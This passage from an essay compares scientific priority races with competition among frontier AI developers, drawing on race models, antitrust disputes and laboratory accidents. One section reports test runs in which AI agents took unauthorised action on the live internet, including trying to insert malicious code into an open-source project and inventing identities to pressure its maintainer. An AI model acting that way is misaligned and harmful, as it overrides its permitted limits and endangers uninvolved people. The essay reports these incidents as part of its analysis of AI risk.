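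### Shares for staff

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so losing a round can directly cost employees money. An OpenAI engineer whose shares would have been worth $2 million at the valuation the company first sought would have had about $1.79 million in shares at the valuation it got.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, while employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within five days. Money was probably not their only reason, since many of them were loyal to Altman. But a board that wants to slow a company down for safety can expect opposition from employees whose savings depend on its growth.

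Some people are willing to give up the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the requirement to sign in order to keep them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It has also tried to give some decisions to people with no financial stake, through a trust that can choose most of the board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, employees also get a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the founders can together overrule the trust. The final decision could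 therefore rest with people who own many shares. They may also be the people who worry most about the technology, so it is hard to predict how they would vote.

Shares also give staff a reason to be cautious, since a serious accident could make the shares worthless. But their value can't fall below zero, so once an accident is bad enough to ruin the company, shareholders lose nothing more from any further harm to the public.

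AI researchers may be better protected against losing a race than young scientists are, even though AI companies are less protected than universities. An experienced AI researcher whose company loses can usually get a job at the one that won, while a postdoc who gets scooped may have nothing comparable to offer another laboratory.

### Scientists who race for money

Discoveries can also make universities rich, as the dispute over CRISPR patents shows. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published a way to cut DNA at a chosen spot using a bacterial enzyme. Six months later Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts published a method for doing this in human cells. By then both sides had applied for patents. Berkeley had applied first, but the Broad asked for a faster review and got its patent in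 2014.

American law at the time favoured whoever invented something first, so the lawyers argued for years over what each laboratory had known and when. The patent office's appeal board sided with the Broad in 2017 and again in 2022. In 2025 a federal court told the board to reconsider part of the second decision. A lot of money depended on the outcome. In 2023 the drug company Vertex, which sells a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, agreed to pay $50 million up front to the company that holds the Broad's licence.

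The credit, however, went to Doudna and Charpentier, who won the Nobel Prize in 2020, while Zhang did not. Credit and money are separate rewards, but the same experiments can earn both, so we can't infer from the scientists' hurry in 2012 which they wanted more. The lawsuits are better evidence of the priorities of the universities, which kept fighting over the money long after the Nobel committee awarded the prize.

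Virginijus Šikšnys, a biochemist in Vilnius, sent similar findings to the journal *Cell* in April 2012, about two months before Doudna and Charpentier submitted theirs to *Science*. *Cell* rejected his paper without review, and by the time another journal published it in September, Doudna and Charpentier's paper was already out. Šikšnys later shared a major prize with them but not the Nobel, and no licence fee could have made up for missing it.

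### AI companies that race for credit

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results that its AI had produced. Scott Aaronson described them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Customers don't pay for a proof like this, and OpenAI gave it away, much as a mathematician would.

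OpenAI may not have wanted credit for the same reasons a mathematician does. A famous proof is a very good advertisement for a model, and OpenAI was about to raise money. Its researchers may well have wanted recognition for its own sake, but recognition can also bring the company sales, investment and job applications. OpenAI also provided a version of the proof that the program Lean could check, so a company can sometimes be both fast and careful in mathematics. That is much harder when it has to find out whether a model is safe.

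Anthropic's race for credit led to an old-fashioned priority dispute. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 copies of Claude, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than the company suggested (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them.

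Anthropic announced the enzyme system before anyone knew what it did, perhaps to be first, or perhaps simply because it was a striking demonstration a few weeks before the company filed to go public. Either way, if Anthropic lost the credit, it would lose one good story among many, whereas a young biologist could lose the main result of several years' work.

### Does money press harder than reputation?

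A company can raise money for a model it hopes to build next year, but then it has to build it. Scientists also win grants for work they haven't done, but the sums are far smaller, and they don't have to repay them if a rival beats them. Credit is also more limited than money. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize in a field each year, while a successful AI product can earn more as more people use it.

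A bigger prize doesn't always make people hurry more, though. In Hill and Stein's model of a priority race, leaving aside a discount for rewards that come later,

**reward = importance of the project × quality of the work × expected share of the credit**

Working longer on a project improves its quality but gives a rival more time to publish first. If the project becomes twice as important, the scientist has twice as much to lose both from getting scooped and from doing poor work, so the best time to publish stays the same. Important projects still get rushed in the model, but only because they attract more competitors.

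The same reasoning applies to an AI developer when testing improves something customers pay for, such as whether the model's code works, but not when testing is meant to protect third parties. A larger market makes beating a rival more valuable, but it doesn't increase what the company pays if, for example, a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital. For harms like that, more money does increase the pressure to cut back on testing.

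Competition for credit may put more pressure on an individual than competition for money. Investors can spread their risk by owning shares in several AI companies, and Google can own part of Anthropic, but a doctoral student can't own part of a rival's paper. I expect a postdoc with one unpublished result to be more desperate than most engineers at an AI company. But engineers usually don't decide when to release a model. The people who do are responsible for the company's revenue, debts and next funding round, and money probably puts more pressure on them than credit does on the head of a laboratory.

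One reply is that developers have a commercial reason to be careful, because a reputation for safety is worth money. A business that trusts a developer with its customers' data may pay more for that developer's model, and will probably leave if something goes wrong. Mills notes that some people already see openly available models as a safer alternative.

But being careful can also drive customers away. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay buying or go elsewhere. The refusal may well have impressed people who care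 about safety, so its overall effect on sales is hard to judge.

Customers can also reward only the safety they can see. They notice when a model leaks data or deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether its developer spent two weeks or two months testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. So they won't pay more for the longer testing.

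## How many rivals there are and what they can see of each other

Counts of competitors suggest that scientific races have fewer rivals than the race to release frontier AI. This is nearly the opposite of how people tend to picture them, with many laboratories chasing one scientific prize and OpenAI competing mainly with its closest rival. The 1,611 races that Hill and Stein found in the Protein Data Bank involved 3,279 projects, only 57 more than if every race had two, so at least 96 percent of the races had exactly two teams. About five companies compete at the AI frontier.

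Science feels crowded because almost any laboratory could be a rival. Thousands of them can work out the shape of a protein, and a team seldom knows which others, if any, have picked the same one. About 95 percent of the projects counted had no rival when they finished. The count leaves out teams that gave up early, so real races are somewhat more crowded than this, but the typical competitor is still a single laboratory that the team doesn't know. A team that does have a rival will probably face a different one next time, or none.

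### A few companies that know each other

The five American companies at or near the frontier, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), hire each other's staff, try each other's models on launch day and compete again in the market every few months.

Some companies further behind publish their models for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and are some months behind the best American ones. In the release race, that gap is small enough to limit what the leaders can charge for work that an older model does well. In the capability race, a follower matters mainly if the leaders slow down. A company six months behind can catch up with leaders that pause for six months, so the leaders have to consider more rivals when deciding whether to pause than when planning their next launch.

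Cost keeps the number of frontier AI developers small. The people who run the Protein Data Bank usually put the cost of determining a structure at about $100,000, and academic teams can often collect their X-ray data for free at a publicly funded facility. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for nearly 100,000 structures. A new frontier developer needs money on that scale before it has any customers, and it has to hire from the small pool of people who have trained such models before. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, caught up within a few years, but few other founders could have raised the money.

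### What another rival adds

More rivals seem to make a race more dangerous, though the reason is less obvious. Much of the later theory starts from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

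If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity is therefore the prize gap between the winner and a loser. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a team with an enmity of 0.4, which considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

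Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team's AI is the one that finishes first, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

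**safety level = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)**

and teams choose complete safety if the result is 1 or more.

An extra rival makes each team less likely to be the one whose AI matters, so each worries less about its own carelessness, even though shortcuts don't help it win any more than before. Every team reasons this way, so the team that wins will also have worried less.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1. The first two enmity values are the citation penalty that structural biologists actually suffer when they are scooped and the penalty they expect.

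| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.59 | 15% | 66% |
| 1 (losing is as bad as disaster) | 50% | 80% |

These results show that the prize gap and the number of rivals amplify each other's effect on risk. When the gap is small, five teams are almost as safe as two, but with the gap that biologists imagine, going from two teams to five more than quadruples the risk. The results aren't predictions about biology, where one team's mistake doesn't wipe out everybody's reward.

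More teams can also make the race safer in one version of the model, where each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field when capability matters much more than risk-taking.

Bova and colleagues looked for a way to make the race safer without removing any teams, and considered a windfall clause. Under such a clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, so the winner has less to gain. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half, and consider the money being given away 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the chance of disaster in the example above falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to break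 it.

### Racing for a prize nobody should want

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its precautions but did not model the resources those precautions require. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

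They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms skimp so much on safety that achieving AGI has negative value for the winner, but they race anyway.

An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose two companies are racing. The first to finish gains 100 if it avoids a disaster, but it has a 40 percent chance of causing one, in which case each company loses 200. The winner's expected result is then 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, and the loser's is −0.4 × 200, or −80. If both stay in and are equally likely to win, each can expect −50 on average. A company that drops out can expect −80, because the other still finishes and takes the same risk. Both therefore stay in, although each would have had zero if neither had started.

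Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. She said a firm that will suffer from the disaster anyway "may as well participate" and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms in this position may sincerely want rules that bind all of them. This would explain why executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions. But a company that only wanted to keep newcomers out might also ask for regulation, so we can't infer a company's motive from the request alone.

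The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms and safer when there are many. Whether five companies is above or below the critical number depends on how dangerous AGI would be and how much safety spending would help, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

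A more encouraging result is that if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This only works if the rivals can see what the firm is doing.

### Learning about a rival too late

Most scientists who lose a priority race find out about their rival too late to do much about how carefully they did the experiments, or to slow down when the other team does. They can still hurry the paper out or accept second place.

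In the Armstrong model, this ignorance makes disaster less likely. When μ and enmity are both 1 and neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. When both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 67 percent, because the leading team can see how far ahead it is and cuts its precautions to the point where the other team has nothing to gain by undercutting it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so at an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. The danger is therefore greatest when the race is close and both teams know it.

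Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own, though knowing none of the capabilities is still safest.

Structural biologists know very little about their rivals and greatly overestimate their chance of getting scooped. The teams in the model also lack information, but they judge their odds correctly. More information might reassure biologists, who would usually learn that they have no rivals, but it would worry AI developers, who would usually learn that a rival is close.

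The teams in Armstrong's model also choose only once and can't respond to one another, whereas AI developers choose repeatedly. A company that can see its rival slow down has less reason to fear slowing down itself.

### When companies can hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is enough. In their model, introduced earlier, two firms risk a shared disaster if either gets ahead of safety research. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that safety research can cope with, rises at a speed *g* below 1. A firm is racing if it develops at speed 1. Two firms at the threshold are pacing if they both develop at speed *g*, which keeps them level with it.

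A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's capability in each unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)α. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with these two numbers. The actual risk of disaster may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing equally unattractive.

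- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.** They earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so even a perfectly enforced agreement to pace wouldn't appeal to them.
- **Between the two numbers, they may race or pace.** Each is willing to pace if the other will, but each will race against a rival that always races.
- **Above (1 − *g*)α, endless racing breaks down and pacing survives.** The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

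In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. For every unit of current profit, two tied firms have a future worth 0.40 if they pace and 0.345 if they race. A firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. Slowing down would lose it about 1.5 percent, so it keeps racing, even though a tied pair would be 16 percent better off pacing together.

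Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it moved at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm would give up only a tenth of its speed by staying within the safe limit. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be more than enough to rule out endless racing. If safety research moved at 5 percent of top speed, racing would be the only outcome at the same hazard. Firms also lose too much by waiting when capability is already far above the threshold, so those that put off slowing down may reach a point where they no longer want to.

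In the middle region, each firm can deter the other from racing ahead by threatening to race from then on if it does. Companies that expect to compete for years can make this threat, but two laboratories that happen to choose the same protein once can't.

The threat of retaliation is weaker if there is a lag between building a model and releasing it, because a firm can cheat during the lag without being seen. If doing safety research slows a firm to half of its top speed, a firm that secretly skips it for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed work. Its rival can retaliate when it finds out, but it never catches up, because both firms are then going as fast as they can.

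The amount of secrecy that makes pacing fail depends on the danger. With the numbers in the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing fails once the lag is longer than about 55 percent of the average time a race would last before a disaster. If the hazard were above the upper boundary, pacing could continue with any lag. Even with a very short lag, both firms might still race.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them and track their unreleased models. A company might welcome this for selfish reasons, since proof that it isn't racing gives its rivals less reason to race.

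### Trusting a rival to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that developing the technology is dangerous, even if a model stays hidden and nobody uses it, and that a firm that stops developing stops for good. If each of two firms can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If that information arrives slowly enough, a firm that stops can't show it in time for its rival to follow, so both may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain.

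They then let each firm suspect that its rival is the kind that will never stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. When it is high, two sensible firms almost always stop. In between, either can happen, and better information can at first make matters worse. If each firm can quickly find out that its rival has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

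Having more rivals probably weakens restraint most by making it harder to trust that all of them will hold back. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that each rival won't race on regardless, and its doubts about them are independent. With four rivals instead of one, its confidence that nobody will race on falls from 90 percent to 66 percent, even without counting the Chinese developers. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of trust covers only two firms, so the exact effect of adding more is unknown, but a group of five needs more trust than a pair.

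Armstrong and colleagues seem to conclude that information is dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh that it mostly helps, but they are talking about different information. A company has a reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, and a reason to slow down when it learns that a rival has slowed down. Launches, benchmark scores and prices show AI developers how capable a rival's released model is, but reveal little about how fast the rival is working on the next one. Developers therefore see the information most likely to make them rush and miss much of what might reassure them.

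An outside evaluator could help with this if it reported whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing exactly how capable its internal models were. But the companies would first have to agree on a pace, which is risky under American law.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Two laboratories that find out in time that they have the same result sometimes agree to submit their papers together, so that a journal can publish them side by side and both teams share the credit. No law stops them, but customers can sue companies that agree to hold back competing products.

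On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the makers of all four in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They sued on behalf of subscribers across the country, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each responded in agreement.

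The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove their case, because antitrust law punishes agreements, and public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement to do anything in particular. But such a suit can discourage companies even if they win. If a company can be sued for replying to an essay, its lawyers will worry much more about a meeting where rivals compare training schedules.

Amodei had expected this kind of trouble, and his essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller takes a view closer to Altman's. Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different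 degrees of protection.

Other specialists mostly oppose a special exemption as well. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts, and the most common answer was that Congress shouldn't create an exemption but guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe. One wanted prompt replies, which matter when a new model comes out every few months. Another thought a standard-setting body could handle safety within existing law. The Chamber represents businesses and published the answers without names or exact numbers, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many lawyers accept each one.

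One of the experts raised a harder problem, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that engineers who had to underbid each other would do cheap and dangerous work. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. The engineers' argument is uncomfortably close to the case for slowing AI, which is that developers will cut corners on safety if they have to compete on speed. A shared testing standard should be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, even if the delay would do more for safety.

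Politicians are divided over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also dismissed the request as a ruse, though they proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

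The suspicion is reasonable, because having few rivals makes it easier to agree on high prices as well as on a safe pace. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

Antitrust law still leaves companies some ways to slow down. Any company can slow down on its own, even in response to seeing a rival do so. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models show restraint this way, each following its own interest and watching the other without signing anything. The government can also impose a limit on every company without the companies having to agree among themselves. Even the plaintiffs in California say they don't object to companies asking for regulation.

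An American limit wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, however. If the American companies slowed down for longer than their few months' lead over their Chinese competitors, they would face more rivals at the frontier when they sped up again, and they would have no history of mutual restraint with the new ones.

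## Who is harmed when a shortcut goes wrong

The prize and the rivals determine how much someone can gain from a shortcut, but their own risk depends on what share of the possible harm would fall on them. That share differs between scientists and AI developers, and it changes with the size of the accident. A mistake that embarrasses its maker, an injury to a few people, and harm to the public at large therefore need separate treatment.

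### Mistakes that embarrass their maker

In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers. A home-made computer program had swapped two columns of data, which made the protein structures wrong. Some biochemists whose experiments contradicted those structures had struggled to publish their results. Chang's reputation suffered, but much of the harm fell on other laboratories, which lost time because of the mistake.

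In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard, a hurried answer to ChatGPT, with a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. The claim itself hurt almost nobody, but Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion that day, partly because investors were also worried about Microsoft's new AI search engine.

An AI developer can lose more from small mistakes like these than everyone else combined, while a scientist often loses less. Fear of embarrassment gives a developer a good reason to test whatever customers and journalists will try on launch day.

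### Injuries to a few people

People who work with dangerous microbes are often the first to catch them. The World Health Organization's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) mentions two laboratory cases of the lung disease SARS, one in Singapore in September 2003 and one in Taiwan that December. Neither patient infected anyone else, and both recovered.

Anyone who skips a precaution at the bench therefore risks their own health. But the head of the laboratory, who sets the deadlines and gets much of the credit, may seldom handle the virus. A student doing the experiment can bear a large share of the risk while the professor who wants it finished quickly bears little.

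An AI developer's staff are even less exposed than the student. A badly tested model can't infect the engineers who work on it, and it endangers them no more than it endangers other users. The first people it injures are likely to be customers.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o, the model he used, a day before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the parents are right about the testing, OpenAI took a shortcut in the release race that put users at risk rather than the people who chose to take it.

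### Harm to the public

In spring 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and spread. WHO believed the first person to fall ill was a 26-year-old postgraduate student who had been doing research at the National Institute of Virology, where scientists worked with the live virus. She became ill in March. Her mother looked after her, caught the disease and died, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*.

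A 20-year-old nurse also fell ill, and *SARS Update* (2004), from the American public health agency CDC, linked five more cases to close contact with her. One was a 49-year-old retired doctor who entered hospital on April 12 and happened to share a ward with the nurse, who was being treated for pneumonia. The doctor developed symptoms a week later and was soon in critical condition.

The ninth patient was another researcher at the institute. Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* reports that both researchers were graduate students. The other seven patients, including the only one who died, did not work at the institute.

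Before anyone suspected SARS, seven hospitals had seen patients in open wards, and two patients had travelled long distances by train. Beijing isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people, and no new cases appeared after April 29. The authorities were lucky that people with SARS aren't infectious until they have symptoms, so health workers can find a patient's contacts before those contacts infect others. The same lapse with a strain of flu could have been much harder to contain.

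Chinese investigators later blamed a batch of virus that researchers had tried to kill and then used in an ordinary laboratory without properly checking that it was dead. The health ministry disciplined five officials, including the head of China's disease control centre, but they suffered much less harm than the student or her mother.

Someone other than the experimenter can be the first to fall ill. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, became the last person known to have died of smallpox, though nobody who handled the virus in the laboratory caught it.

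AI developers have not caused a public disaster, but their models have already acted against outsiders during a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

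Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. They also invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code. The institute, which had turned off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, says no harm resulted. The maintainer was still exposed to a model they weren't using, in a version no company had released.

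Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in tests that one outside partner built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet.

These tests were precautions rather than shortcuts, so they don't show that competition made anyone careless, but they do show that a developer can endanger strangers before it sells anything. The first person endangered by Mythos 5 had nothing to do with Anthropic or the institute, while the first people endangered by the Beijing virus included two who worked with it.

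### What brings losses back to the developer

If a developer's mistakes don't put it in physical danger, other people have to hold it accountable. The most direct way is to sue, but American law on AI is unsettled. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a law assigning liability when a frontier model harms somebody. Injured people rely on ordinary state law, and usually have to show that the developer was negligent or its product was defective.

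Whether a chatbot counts as a product is open to argument. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed on the basis that its app was a product. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

From December 9, 2026, European Union members must apply a new product liability directive that covers software, including AI. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If a defect is likely but the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove it, a court can presume the product was defective.

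Such laws work better for users, whose conversations are on record, than for people who never used the model, particularly if a criminal used it or several companies' AI agents were involved. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that developers would have to pay for many of the harms that arise when AI agents interact, because establishing who caused them is so hard.

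Insurance then moves some of the cost back off the developer. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI mishaps seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. A developer with such a policy has less reason to be careful, unless its insurer charges more for carelessness or requires precautions. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, which leaves more of the risk with the developer.

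Insurance never covered the largest losses. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. Trout estimates that even a large company can't buy more than about $20 billion of cover by combining policies.

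A developer that has an accident can also lose customers, and so can its rivals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to do the same to the AI industry. A developer that counts only its own lost sales will ignore the sales its rivals lose.

Fines shift very little of the harm back onto the developer. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at that pace. A fine of that size would hurt, but the limit depends on the company's sales,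 not on how much damage the model did.

### A company can't lose more than it is worth

Even a perfect court can only take what a company has. If a company worth 1,000 causes harm of 500 and has to pay for all of it, it loses 500. Harm of 2,000 or 20,000 would cost it the same 1,000.

Now suppose two more weeks of testing would cost the company 15 and lower the chance of the 20,000 harm by one percentage point. The testing is worth 200 to the world but only 10 to the company, so the company skips it. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

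The largest developers can pay for a lot of damage. Trout points out that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment wouldn't ruin any of them. But a catastrophe could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A company valued at $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, could pay for at most 9 percent of such a loss, and probably much less, because its value would collapse as soon as people knew what it had done.

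The risk of a limited loss can be a surprisingly weak deterrent, even when the loss would fall on whoever took the shortcut. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which careless competitors move faster but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have won. Competitors copy whoever is doing well. In a short race where carelessness makes a competitor one and a half times as fast, they would all do better by being careful once the chance of a setback is above 33 percent, but careful behaviour takes over only above 78 percent. In between, careless competitors win often enough that others imitate them, and everyone ends up worse off.

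The setback in that model is more like bankruptcy than a laboratory infection. A bankrupt company loses what it had gained, and its managers can find other jobs, but a biologist who catches SARS may lose much more than they could have gained from any paper.

### Asking permission first

Because compensation after harm is unreliable, governments and universities also control dangerous biological research in advance. At American institutions that receive federal money for such research, a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution must approve many experiments on genetically altered pathogens. For the most dangerous experiments, the funding agency can do its own review and refuse to fund the work.

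In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or contagious, until a stricter policy was ready. Violators could lose federal life-sciences grants for up to five years. That could close a laboratory, so the penalty is much more severe for a laboratory than a $1 million fine is for an AI developer.

The people who approve an experiment mostly won't share the credit if it succeeds, so they have little reason to accept a risk to be first. The system still has gaps. A committee approves a plan but can't see what a tired student does at the bench. The university benefits from the research its own committee reviews, and scientists with private money can avoid much of the process.

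An American AI developer doesn't need comparable approval to train a model or start using it internally. The White House Accord commits developers to audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties. The decision to go ahead therefore rests mainly with people who will gain if the company wins.

### A disaster that strikes everyone

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer wouldn't hold back even if it expected to be among the victims, however bad the disaster.

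In Tan's model, two players, which could be companies or countries, are close to building AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a benefit *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of that benefit and the leader gets the rest. If the AI isn't safe, each player loses *D*.

**leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I***

**follower's payoff = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D***

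The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But the leader gains from deploying only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two values the suicide region. In it, each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though the leader expects a loss.

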